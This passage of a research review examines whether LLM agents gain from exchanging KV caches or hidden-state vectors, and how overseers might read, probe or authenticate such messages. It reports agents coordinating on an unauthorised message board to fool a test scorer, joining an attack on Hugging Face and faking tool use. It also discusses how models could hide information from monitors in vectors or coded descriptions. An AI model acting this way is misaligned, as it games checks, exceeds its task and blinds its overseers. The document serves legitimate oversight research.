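|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K | 8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500 | 8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

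In the first row, adding a message about a different question lowered the 4B model's score by about six points, and using a message about the right question instead raised it by about five, so the messages seem to have almost no effect overall. On MATH-500, where the messages helped most, more than half of the 4B model's gain and most of the 8B model's gain also appeared when the messages were about other problems.

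With self-generated messages, the 8B model gained nothing on MATH-500 from a message about the problem it was solving, but eight points from a message about a different problem. It is hard to see why an irrelevant message would help more, and the difference may be due to chance. The comparison used 40 problems and a single run, so eight points is about three problems. Zhang and Emu don't claim that any of the smaller effects are negligible, because their samples are too small to rule out effects of more than a point.

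Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, ran a larger study and fixed their analysis before seeing the results. Their first test used facts that only the sender had. The sender read a list pairing four nonsense names with nonsense "signal words", and the receiver had to choose which name went with a given word. Qwen3-8B chose correctly in all 1,500 attempts when it had the sender's cache, but only 23% to 25% of the time when the cache came from a sender that had read an irrelevant list, which is about as good as guessing.

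Four other models showed the same pattern. With the sender's cache, three were nearly perfect and Mistral-Nemo-12B got 84% to 86% right. When the cache came from another question, receivers gave the answer that fitted the wrong list about 64% of the time. This shows that the channel carries facts and that receivers will use them even when they are misleading.

On ordinary benchmarks, the cache's content hardly mattered. Cheng and colleagues ran each comparison five times, with 500 questions per run. The right cache and a wrong one gave average scores within 2.8 points of each other on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge with three sizes of Qwen3, and on MedQA with the 8B model. On MedQA, the receiver needed a well-formed cache, but which question the cache was about made little difference. Replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, while replacing it with another question's cache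 lowered it by only 0.4.

The limit was set at 2.8 because Zou and colleagues had reported an average gain of 2.8% over text teams. A limit that wide does not rule out a real gain of one or two points, about the size of the advantage over text in the LatentMAS tables. The GSM8K and ARC-Challenge questions also came from public training sets. If the models had memorised some of them, the receiver would have needed the messages even less.

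Cheng and colleagues' result for the 4B model on GSM8K conflicts with the five-point benefit Zhang and Emu found. Cheng and colleagues used five times as many questions, so their estimate probably deserves more weight, although the two teams drew questions from different parts of the dataset.

The right content may add so little partly because the agents have little new information to exchange. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, presented at ICML 2026, examined the hidden states of a four-agent latent team. Each agent's role was easy to identify from its states, but the agents mostly held the same information. The states also contained signs of whether an answer was correct, but these were just as strong in a single model working alone.

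### A translator that hardly needs its sender

LatentMAS needs no training, so its wrong messages are unaltered caches from other questions. C2C is a trained translator between different models, and its training may help the receiver whether or not the sender provides useful information.

Wu and colleagues tested a translator that C2C's developers released, with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender and Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver. On ARC-Challenge, the messages raised the receiver's accuracy by 15.44 points, but the pairing gain was only 0.42 points. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, the system gain was 13.40 points and the pairing gain was zero. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, the system gain was 12.29 points, and the receiver was slightly more accurate with wrong messages than with right ones.

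In another test of C2C, the translator's output was averaged over messages from five other questions, which should blur most of the content of any one message. The receiver still scored 41.2% on MMLU-Redux, compared with 42.9% with the right message and 30.6% on its own. The translator takes both the sender's and the receiver's caches as input, so it could have learned to improve the receiver's cache directly.

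If a channel carries what the sender knows, a better sender should help more. Wu and colleagues kept Qwen2.5-0.5B as the receiver and replaced a 0.6B sender with larger ones, up to 8B. The sender's own accuracy on MMLU-Redux rose by 29.85 points, but the receiver's rose by only 3.54. But they had to train the translators for these pairs themselves, and the receiver often did worse with them than alone. Results from the released translator are therefore better evidence about C2C as its developers intended it.

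Cheng and colleagues also ran C2C through their test with facts that only the sender had, and detected no transfer. KVComm, which sends the cache from only some layers, transferred part of the information. Only LatentMAS, which sends the full cache, transferred it nearly perfectly. C2C wasn't designed for this kind of task, so its failure is weak evidence about translators in general.

### Training the receiver to use the content

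Draft-KV, the method Wu and colleagues propose, changes both the message and the training. The sender writes a draft answer in text, then sends the keys and values for the draft's tokens. A translator with about a million parameters converts them for the receiver, which reads them through a separate attention branch. Both language models stay frozen.

The training has three stages. In the first, the receiver sees only the vectors and has to reproduce a text that the sender has processed. The text includes a unique key, so the receiver can't guess all of it. In the second stage, the sender drafts answers to questions and the receiver learns to give the correct answer with the help of the drafts' vectors. The third stage continues with multiple-choice science questions and minimises

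$$N^M + 0.1\,\max(0,\; N^D - N^R - 0.1)$$

averaged over the questions. Each *N* measures how unlikely the receiver finds the correct answer, with the right message (*M*), a wrong message (*D*) or no message (*R*). The second term applies only when a wrong message does noticeable harm, and trains the receiver to resist it. This keeps the method from achieving a large pairing gain simply by making wrong messages more damaging.

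Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 78.0% on MMLU-Redux with the right message from Qwen3-8B, 36.4% with a wrong one and 37.5% with none. The right message did better than a wrong one or none in all 35 comparisons in which the sender and receiver had the same question. The average gain also grew with sender size, rising by 32.6 points from the 0.6B sender to the 8B sender.

The gain depended on the sender's draft. When a 1.7B sender passed on its cache of the question instead, accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 83.5% to 49.8%, and the pairing gain fell from 45.9 points to 0.2. The receiver already had the question, so another model's reading of it added little beyond what that model's attempt at an answer could provide. Accuracy on MMLU-Redux also fell, from 65.1% to 52.4%, without the first stage of learning to read the vectors.

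Wu and colleagues also split the evidence for a question between the two models. In this setup, a wrong message lowered accuracy by 11 points on average compared with no message. Even with the right message, the receiver did worse than it did alone in six of the 14 comparisons, mostly when the sender was weak.

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) trained a much smaller channel. Its agents are diffusion models, which revise a whole answer over many passes, and each message consists of four vectors of 128 numbers, or 1 KiB in total. Two agents each got one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. The receiver scored 72.6% without messages, 80.8% with the right ones and 46.8% with wrong ones. The pairing gain is therefore 34 points, but most of it comes from wrong messages lowering the score by about 26 points, while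 right ones raised it by only about eight.

Accuracy rose to 87.8% when the agents finished processing their own facts and then exchanged one message, instead of communicating four times along the way. But in another task, one agent had a table of codes and only the other knew which code they needed. A request and a reply gave 100% accuracy, while a single late exchange gave 10.8%. A channel can therefore look useless because the agents used it at the wrong time.

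These channels are also task-specific. Gazzaev and colleagues trained a separate one for each task and found no detectable benefit when they reused one on a different task. A trained method can also fail the test with wrong messages. When Deng and colleagues supplied hidden states from an unrelated passage, the method that had at first looked best for passing on hidden states failed, and they credited a lower-scoring method instead.

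### Is the content better than text?

Even if the receiver uses a latent message, a text message might have done just as well. *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents* (Wenzel, 2026) compared the two using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into features, only a few of which are active at a time. A simple classifier identified the concept an agent was communicating 99.4% of the time from these features, but 80.4% of the time from the text channel. Converting the states to text and back removed 88% of the features and introduced different ones.

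However, the lost features didn't seem to matter for the task. On tasks about concepts expressed in different languages, the latent channel matched text but never outperformed it, and adding latent features to a text message didn't help. Wenzel had expected models to have concepts too complex for text, but concluded that the lost features mostly describe the form of the words. That conclusion covers one fairly simple kind of task, and Wenzel says deeper tasks are needed to find any practical advantage.

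Draft-KV seems to provide such an advantage. It beat text in 33 of the 35 comparisons with a shared question, by 5.85 points on average, although both methods passed on the same draft. But Wu and colleagues had trained the translator to make the vectors useful, and they hadn't trained the receiver to use the text. With the 8B sender, the text version scored 72.1% on MMLU-Redux, less than the sender's own 75.0%. The small receiver evidently had trouble using an answer it had been given, and some training might have fixed that.

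*HyLaT* (2026), which proposes a mixture of latent and text messages, includes a fairer comparison. It trains a text-only version of its system on the same data as the mixed one, along with a version that communicates in vectors until the final round. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that their method, Interlat, outperformed models fine-tuned to write out a chain of thought, and that its agents actually used the latent information. They call their work a feasibility study. Trained channels may well do better than training-free ones such as LatentMAS, but it is less clear whether they beat equally well-trained text.

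### Speed without better answers

Equal accuracy may be good enough if latent messages let a team of agents finish sooner, as LatentMAS did in tests by Zou and colleagues. This speed is a good reason to prefer vectors when a company needs several agents. But if messages about other questions work equally well, the company could save more time by removing the agents that send them.

The argument that latent messages save time is strongest when the sender has read something the receiver hasn't and can pass it on without writing a report. Draft-KV doesn't save this time because the sender has to write its draft before it can send the vectors.

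### From short tests to long projects

Nearly all of these experiments use models with at most 14 billion parameters, teams of two to four agents, and questions that take one short exchange to answer. *AI 2027* describes hundreds of thousands of much more capable agents that work together for months. The experiments could overstate or understate how much latent messages would help such a project.

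These experiments may underestimate how much latent messages help on long projects, where agents know different things. An agent that has spent a day tracing a bug, for example, has learned a great deal that the other agents haven't. Work like this resembles the nonsense lists, where the messages were necessary, more than GSM8K, where every agent has the whole problem. An AI company could also train its models from the start to communicate in vectors, whereas C2C, Draft-KV and the diffusion channel all connect models that stay frozen.

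But a fact that only one agent knows is often easy to write down. Qwen3-8B also got every question about the nonsense lists right when the list was in its prompt as text. For vectors to speed up research much more than text could, agents would need knowledge that is slow or difficult to put into words, such as a detailed understanding of a large codebase. None of these benchmarks tests whether agents can pass on that kind of knowledge.

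Errors also matter more over many exchanges. If a fact passes through ten agents, each transfer succeeds 85% of the time, as with Mistral-Nemo, and nobody corrects mistakes, the fact arrives intact only about 20% of the time. Irrelevant or outdated entries in a shared memory bank could also do harm, as some of the wrong messages did. If the entries were text, another agent or a person might notice that one was about the wrong experiment.

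Gazzaev and colleagues suggest software engineering as the next test. One agent would see the specification, and others would see the source files or the test results. The experimenters would then swap the agents' messages to check whether the agents needed the right ones to produce working code. To inform a takeoff forecast, the test would also need a comparison team that communicates in text, with the same training and computing power, and projects long enough for mistakes to build up.

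## Can people read and check what agents send in vectors?

An overseer who intercepts a latent message sees only numbers, but existing methods can turn some of them into words. Researchers developed most of these methods to study what goes on inside ordinary language models. The table lists the main ones.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the vocabulary | A hidden state | A ranked list of words | Misses information the model uses but isn't ready to put into words |
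| Probe | A hidden state, after training on labelled examples | A score for one property, such as deception | Finds only what someone thought to look for |
| Trained describer | A hidden state | A few paragraphs of text | Invents details and is expensive to run |

Many latent messages are KV caches instead of hidden states, but an overseer with access to the sender could record the hidden states it computed the caches from.

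### A list of words for each vector

The simplest way to read a hidden state from an intermediate layer is to apply the output table that the model uses to score its next token. This method, called the logit lens, works well in layers near the output. Earlier layers represent information differently, so the words it produces there are often meaningless.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the difference with a method they call the Jacobian lens. They calculate how a small change to a hidden state at layer *ℓ* would change the final hidden states at that token and all later ones, then average the result over 1,000 prompts:

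$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{scores} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here *t′* is the same token as *t* or a later one, *W*<sub>*U*</sub> is the output table, and norm and softmax only rescale the numbers. Averaging over many prompts picks out the words that a hidden state generally makes the model more likely to output, even if the model never outputs them in the current text.

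They tried the lens on Anthropic's Claude models. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the list included "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced the "spider" part of the hidden states with the equivalent for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions, swaps like this produced the predicted answer 70% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time with the smaller Haiku 4.5. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively higher layers. The lens also listed "secretly" and "trick" when applied to a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code.

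An older variant, the tuned lens, is less useful for this. It is trained to predict the model's final output from a lower layer, so it tends to show the answer rather than the intermediate steps.

The Jacobian lens misses a lot too. Its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and in its basic form it can only show concepts that have a single-token name. The few words active at any moment account for at most 10% of the variance in a hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues found that much of the rest supports automatic processing. For example, Claude must track the number of characters to break lines at about the right width when it continues a text, but numbers appear in the lens only when someone asks about the line's length or asks a question that depends on it.

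A model can therefore use information that the lens doesn't show. A complicated plot might be harder to hide this way than a line width, because tasks that require flexible reasoning depended on the part of the vector that the lens can read. Claude also had trouble keeping a topic out of that part. When Claude was told to ignore a topic while copying an unrelated sentence, the topic showed up less often than when Claude was told to concentrate on it, but more often than when the instructions didn't mention it.

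### Looking for one property

A probe is a small classifier that checks a vector for a single property. To build one for deception, researchers would collect a model's hidden states when it is lying and when it is being honest, then find a direction that separates the two groups. The probe scores a new hidden state by how far it points in that direction. This takes very little computation, so a company could run probes on every message its agents send. Wenzel's classifier for the concepts in latent messages is a probe of this general kind.

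The probe's main weakness is its training examples. If the lies in them come from role-playing exercises, the probe may learn to recognise role-play instead of lying. It will also miss any kind of sabotage that nobody had examples of.

Even when a probe correctly detects something in a vector, the model may not be using it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. When they swapped it for "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they made the same swap and asked the model to continue the passage, it continued in fluent Spanish. The vector contained the name of the language in both cases, but only the first task depended on it.

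### Training a model to describe vectors

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get a description in ordinary sentences by training two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives a hidden state and describes it in text. The second sees only the text and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that let the second get close to the original. The score is

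$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where *h* is the original hidden state, *ĥ* is the rebuilt one and *h̄* is the average hidden state. A score of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the average every time. Their systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions have already helped to find a real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user's first language as Russian. This led the team to training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language.

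They also tested the method on a model that its developers had deliberately given a secret motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the research, reports that an auditor with the descriptions identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% with other tools. That is a large improvement, but the auditor still missed the motive in at least 85% of attempts.

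The method also takes a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens for every vector it reads. At 200 tokens per description, describing the planner's 40 latent steps in the earlier example about bees would take 8,000 tokens for one layer alone. Anthropic says the method is impractical to run on every token of a long transcript. A company might use probes to screen all the messages and generate descriptions only for those that looked suspicious.

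### Readable and faithful translations

A readable description can still be wrong. While Claude was planning a rhyme about a rabbit, one description quoted a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. An overseer can catch this kind of mistake by checking the text, but can't check a claim about the model's private reasoning that way. According to Anthropic's figures, cited in the forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, descriptions of Opus 4.6 were right about the text's general theme 64% of the time, but right about details only 24% of the time.

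The post also tests whether training for accurate reconstruction makes the descriptions true. Both copies of the model normally start by learning from Claude's guesses about what the model might be thinking. In one experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers told Claude to make all of its guesses false. The finished system scored 0.68 for reconstruction, close to the 0.70 for a system trained on normal guesses, though 99.3% of its claims about the text were wrong. Even with normal guesses, only 7.6% of the system's claims were right after the reconstruction training, down from 21% before it.

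One possible explanation is that both systems usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for a decent reconstruction. Training did remove irrelevant material. When the researchers ended every guess with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the system soon stopped repeating it. But false statements that vary with the vector can survive training, because the second copy can learn what they indicate. The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, so larger systems may do better.

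A good reconstruction score is also weak evidence that a description leaves out nothing important. Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for unspoken facts, such as a country that a question implied but didn't name, and split each vector into the part they could read with their lens and the rest. The readable part made up only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the model's answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the rest. A small part of a vector can therefore have a large effect on behaviour, so the 30% of variance left unexplained by a description with a score of 0.7 could include something important.

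Interventions are a better test of faithfulness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description of Claude's planned rhyme. They converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's hidden state. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match the edit. This is evidence that the description captured something the model was using, though it doesn't show that the description was complete.

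Developers could adapt this for latent messages by giving the receiver a vector rebuilt from the translation instead of the original message. If the receiver then behaves differently, either the translation or the rebuilding has lost something that mattered. If it behaves the same way, the translation probably covers what the receiver needed for that task. The original could still contain an instruction that matters only later, so developers would also need to plant known instructions in some messages and count how many appear in the translations.

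### Asking the model for a translation

In *AI 2027*, researchers ask Agent-3 to translate its own vectors, but a misaligned model might lie. The tools available in 2026 reduce this danger somewhat. The Jacobian lens is calculated from the model's weights, so it doesn't rely on the model to answer honestly. The describer does rely on copies of the model, but training rewards them for reconstructing the vector, and a convincing false description would help with that only if it also carried information about the vector.

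That safeguard is weaker than it looks, because the reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on the initial training and a further penalty to keep the text in normal English. If a model was hiding something, two copies of it might learn to pass the information in code within an innocent-looking description.

Asking the model can also work. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have planted a thought in its hidden states, then planted one and asked what it noticed. Claude named the planted concept in most trials, for example reporting lightning when they planted the vector for "lightning". It rarely named the concept when they planted only the part that their lens can't read.

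A bigger doubt is whether any of these methods would work on Agent-3. The Claude models learned from text and do their long reasoning in text, so their internal states are plausibly tied closely to words they might say. Agent-3 would learn to think and communicate through long chains of vectors that it never had to put into words, which might weaken that tie. Evidence from existing latent-reasoning models is mixed. Hao and colleagues could convert some of Coconut's vectors into sensible word probabilities, but Lu and colleagues found little sign of intermediate results in Huginn's vectors.

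Developers might preserve the link between vectors and words through training. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked for its thoughts. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. Removing those words from its hidden states undid most of the improvement. Training a model to explain its latent messages on request might also keep them closer to words, but this is speculative.

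### Recovering private text from a cache

Privacy researchers have tested more directly how much someone can read from a latent message. In *LCGuard*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) studied agents that hold private information, such as details about a user, and share KV caches using LatentMAS. They trained a decoder to recover the private text from the caches, and its success rate was 87% with a chain of four Qwen3-4B agents.

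Their defence is a filter that changes each cache before the agent sends it. The filter and the decoder train against each other. The decoder tries to reduce its reconstruction error, *L*<sub>rec</sub>, while the filter tries to increase that error without spoiling the receiver's work:

$$\min_{\text{filter}} \; L_{\text{task}} - \beta L_{\text{rec}}$$

A larger *β* gives more weight to privacy. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would reward leaks, but its description of the training makes the intention clear.)

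The filter cut the decoder's success rate from 87% to 22%, while task accuracy fell only from 72% to 71%. Adding random noise to the caches cut the success rate to 33% but reduced accuracy to 42%. Training the agents to keep private information out of their written output barely helped, because the information was still in the caches. The results for Gemma 2 9B were similar. The results for Llama are less trustworthy, since the attack and helpfulness scores are identical to three decimal places on two benchmarks.

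An overseer could use the same kind of decoder to check what agents are passing on. But Asif and colleagues trained their decoder on examples where they knew the private text, because it was part of the sender's input. There is no such text for a thought an agent never wrote down. Privacy and oversight can also conflict, because a filter that stops outsiders from reading the caches could also stop the company's own monitors, unless the company keeps the originals.

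### Checking where a message came from

Agents can also send some text with the vectors for people to read. Draft-KV does this in effect, since its sender writes a draft answer first. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) tested whether such text is enough to keep agents honest when they communicate through vectors. They gave several specialist agents different evidence. Each specialist sent a coordinator a short written statement and its full KV cache, and a separate verifier checked the statements.

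With honest specialists, the coordinator got 33.8% of 65 questions exactly right, compared with 23.1% for a matched system that used only text. A difference of seven questions is statistically weak, though tests on larger sets also favoured the caches. The content of the messages seems to have mattered more here than on the benchmarks where every agent has the whole question, since leaving out one essential specialist changed 10 of 21 correct answers.

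Dishonest specialists were much harder to catch when they used the caches. The verifier can read a lie in a written statement, but if a specialist alters its cache instead, the statement can remain plausible and the verifier has no way to compare the two. In one test, accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.7%, and a filter for abnormal vectors didn't flag anything. The attacker in that test had full access to the model's weights, which would be hard for an outsider to get.

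Brito and Baquero got better results by attaching an authentication code, calculated with a secret key, to each cache. The check accepted all 774 genuine caches and rejected all 295 that were altered after sending. When the coordinator discarded the rejected caches, its accuracy returned to 33.8%.

*KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) builds the check into the cache. The sender uses a secret key to add a faint pattern to the cache's keys and values, and a verifier with the secret key looks for that pattern. The verifier gave the right result in all 1,500 handoffs tested, with no false alarms, and accuracy on GSM8K was about the same with marked caches (92.4%) as with unmarked ones (92.0%). After an attack on 17 of the model's 36 layers, the verifier flagged those 17 and no others.

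These checks can show who sent a message and whether anyone changed it on the way, but not whether it is true, because a dishonest agent can attach a valid code to its own false message. Beheshti and Xu also give each agent its own key, but acknowledge that they only partly solve the problem of an agent using its key to mark corrupted output. In *AI 2027*, the dangerous messages come from genuine copies of Agent-4, so they would pass both checks.

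### Is text any safer?

Text is easier to inspect than vectors, but agents can also use it to coordinate without permission, as OpenAI agents did in July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

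Besides the agents' messages, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. The investigators later used these written records to reconstruct the order of events and identify an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task.

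Reading the record was still difficult. The investigation took six days at OpenAI and cost about $400,000 in AI use, because there was far too much text for people to read. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Many of the messages were long strings of capitalised words and abbreviations. Some ordinary words also had special meanings. For example, "poisoned" described an agent that had already seen its answer in a way the scorer might reject. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a project stage, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. If agents used a private vocabulary like this for months, their text could become much harder to follow.

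The record was also partly inaccurate, because about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool use, showing one command while the agent ran another. METR found only small-scale tests of this but couldn't rule out better-hidden cases. The agents showed little interest in altering their chains of thought, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read them. Investigators can't count on that in future, and Astra shows that a model can also leave much less to read in its chain of thought.

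Even so, latent messages would have made the investigation much harder. METR had no access to the main model involved, which was internal to OpenAI, and used a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse what the agents had written. Sol couldn't have read latent messages without a translator. The Jacobian lens requires the weights of the model that produced the vectors, and the describer starts from copies of that model. The investigators would therefore have needed access to the agents' model, or to tools OpenAI had already built for it, to read the messages.

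## How likely are shared vector memory and latent messages in frontier systems?

As of early December 2026, no leading AI company appears to have disclosed that its agents share vector memory or send each other latent messages. This is only weak evidence that none do, because companies rarely publish their designs, and Astra's looping became public only through an anonymous source. But researchers who follow the question closely also treat vector memory as a future possibility. In September, Sheffield and colleagues wrote that some models store memories as text and might in future store activations instead.

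The closest thing to vector memory in a leading model is probably the fixed-size state in the open-weight model Kimi-K3. This state gives the model extra serial depth, which Sheffield and colleagues find somewhat concerning. But such a state normally lasts for a single text, so it isn't the long-term memory that *AI 2027* describes.

### Reusing a cache or sending a message?

Companies store and move KV caches, which can look like latent communication even when the agents exchange no information. For example, if a company's coding agents all start from the same 5,000 tokens of instructions, a server can compute the cache for those instructions once and load it for every agent. This saves time, but the cache encodes only the instructions that every agent would have received anyway.

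A cache acts as a message when the receiver could not have rebuilt it from the text it also receives. Such a cache might carry latent steps, or traces of a report that only the sender has read. If an agent instead hands a copy its full transcript, along with the cache to save rereading, the copy could have rebuilt every entry, and an overseer can read the same transcript.

Cache reuse and latent communication use nearly the same software, so a company could move from reuse to communication just by no longer sending the text. If a company announced that its agents "share a cache", outsiders would also need to know which text each agent receives to tell which of the two it was doing.

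### The case for adoption

The simplest argument for latent messages is speed. Zou and colleagues reported that a chain of agents ran about four times as fast when the agents passed on caches instead of writing text. Copies of the same model can use each other's caches without translation, and links inside a single server are fast enough that cache size hardly matters.

Sheffield and colleagues think that switching to deep recurrence could take a lot of research and engineering, but that connecting the resulting models through vectors might then be very easy. One likely reason is that a model trained to use its own vectors has already learned much of what it needs to use vectors from a copy of itself. On this view, latent messages would soon follow the kind of recurrence in *AI 2027*. Astra probably hasn't brought OpenAI to that point. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*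 explains that a looped transformer of the reported kind passes nothing from one token to the next beyond what an ordinary transformer does.

The forum post *Reinforcement learning scaling might incentivise hidden …* argues that as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training budget, transformers lose some of their training advantage, and companies may turn to designs with hidden reasoning, including "fully recurrent hidden messages". The same argument could apply to teams of agents rewarded for a joint result.

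A separate argument for expecting vector memory comes from a commenter on the post about Astra, who thinks continual learning, in which a model keeps learning as it works, will make something like neuralese hard to avoid. Even a modest version, the commenter argues, would go beyond directories of notes and add data that works like a KV cache but comes from true recurrence. But a company could instead keep training the model's ordinary weights, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2. That would give agents lasting knowledge without a memory bank to read, wipe or lock. Sheffield and colleagues don't count training between tasks as part of a model's reasoning, so it wouldn't raise their measure of depth.

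Competition could push companies towards all of these designs. Mint's *Caution*, an opinion article from September 2026, argues that AI companies can gain a commercial edge by letting more of their models' reasoning stay hidden, and that OpenAI has started a race for that edge. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish news report, repeats The Information's claim that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed recurrent depth. This is some evidence that they are interested in the technique, but companies discuss many techniques they never use, and the claim isn't about messages or memory.

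*AI 2027* adds that AI systems will do much of the engineering. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee, describes a METR study based on extensive access to Anthropic. METR found that, as of October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics replied that Anthropic had redacted too much of the public report for outsiders to judge it, and that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Even if METR is right, AI systems doing the engineering would also make text-based systems easier to improve, so they make any design change more likely to arrive early, but not vectors in particular.

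### The case for staying with text

Companies have little evidence so far that latent messages are worth adopting. Cheng and colleagues found that agents did about as well on ordinary benchmarks with a cache from the wrong question as with one from the right question. Zhang calculated that moving caches can also cost more than it saves at ordinary cloud prices. That objection is strong for agents in different data centres but weak for agents on the same server.

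Agents also have to work with other models, software and people. Deng and colleagues couldn't pass a missing fact between two model families with a simple translator, and better translators need training for each pair. Compilers and search engines return text, so a company would have to keep its agents good at text even if it added vector memory or latent messages.

Latent messages would also mean losing a readable record. Peter Wildeford, policy director at the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together the July attack on Hugging Face. In an exchange reproduced under the post about Astra, Korbak said OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, having wrongly trusted its sandboxes to contain the models. Agents would learn to use latent messages in those training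 runs, so OpenAI would be weakening a safeguard it had just extended.

Text-based agents have also kept improving without a new architecture. *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, an older forum post, argued that language is the only reasonably efficient medium in which pretrained networks can learn to reason and plan. It also said this might be wrong, because reinforcement learning with enough computing power might produce agents that plan without text. So far, developers have mostly had models write more. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that no open model that reasons in text has an opaque serial depth above 17,000 by their measure. They estimate that, if past trends hold, depth at the frontier grows by a factor of about 1.22 a year, doubling every three to four years.

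Research on looping doesn't point clearly towards ever deeper models either. A literature summary by Anthropic's Fable model, included in the post about Astra, suggests that a small number of loops may currently be the best use of computing power. Huginn averaged 32 loops in training, Ouro used four, and Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, used two. The post's author hadn't read most of the papers it covers and still considers the question open.

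### Can models that reason in text become superhuman coders?

An October 2025 forum post argued that companies will have a strong reason to replace text if text-based models stop improving before they can automate AI research. It predicted that the first superhuman coder would use neuralese or another new design, such as one that produces more tokens in each pass.

The argument relies on METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. The post estimated that GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model, had a horizon of 30 minutes without reasoning training. It thought that reasoning training could raise this to at most 195 minutes, and that further reinforcement learning might multiply the result by two or three. So training could multiply a model's original horizon by about 20 at most. A superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 800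 hours:

$$\frac{800 \text{ hours}}{20} = 40 \text{ hours}$$

The pretrained model would therefore need a horizon of 40 hours before it learned to reason. By the post's central estimate, pretraining such a model would take 6.6 × 10²⁹ operations and about 5,000 trillion tokens, far more text than developers could find, according to the post. The post estimated the practical limit at about 2 × 10²⁷ operations. However, the low end of its 95% range for the computation required was 1.8 × 10²⁷, just below that limit, so the conclusion wasn't certain even on the post's own figures.

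METR's 2026 results cast doubt on the expected slowdown. The post's ceiling for a model built on GPT-4.5 was about 3.5 times the time horizon it assumed for GPT-5. METR has since revised its tests, and GPT-5's score of 214 minutes on the new version would put the ceiling at 12 to 13 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16. As far as anyone outside Anthropic knows, both reason in text. Sheffield and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Mythos as evidence that, with some training, current models can cope with having their reasoning reworded, which would be surprising if there were a code hidden in the wording.

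This doesn't conclusively refute the post, because Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models and Mythos may have had much more pretraining than GPT-4.5. Going from 16 hours to 800 would also take a 50-fold increase, or about 5.6 doublings. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, which would mean about two more years. At the older rate of seven months, it would take more than three. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so it would need harder tasks to measure most of that progress. Models have got further using text than the post expected, but nobody has shown that they can reach 800 hours that way.

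### What the forecasters have put a number on

No public forecast or prediction market appears to give a separate probability for shared vector memory or latent messages. Published estimates are mostly about when very capable AI will arrive, regardless of the format it reasons in.

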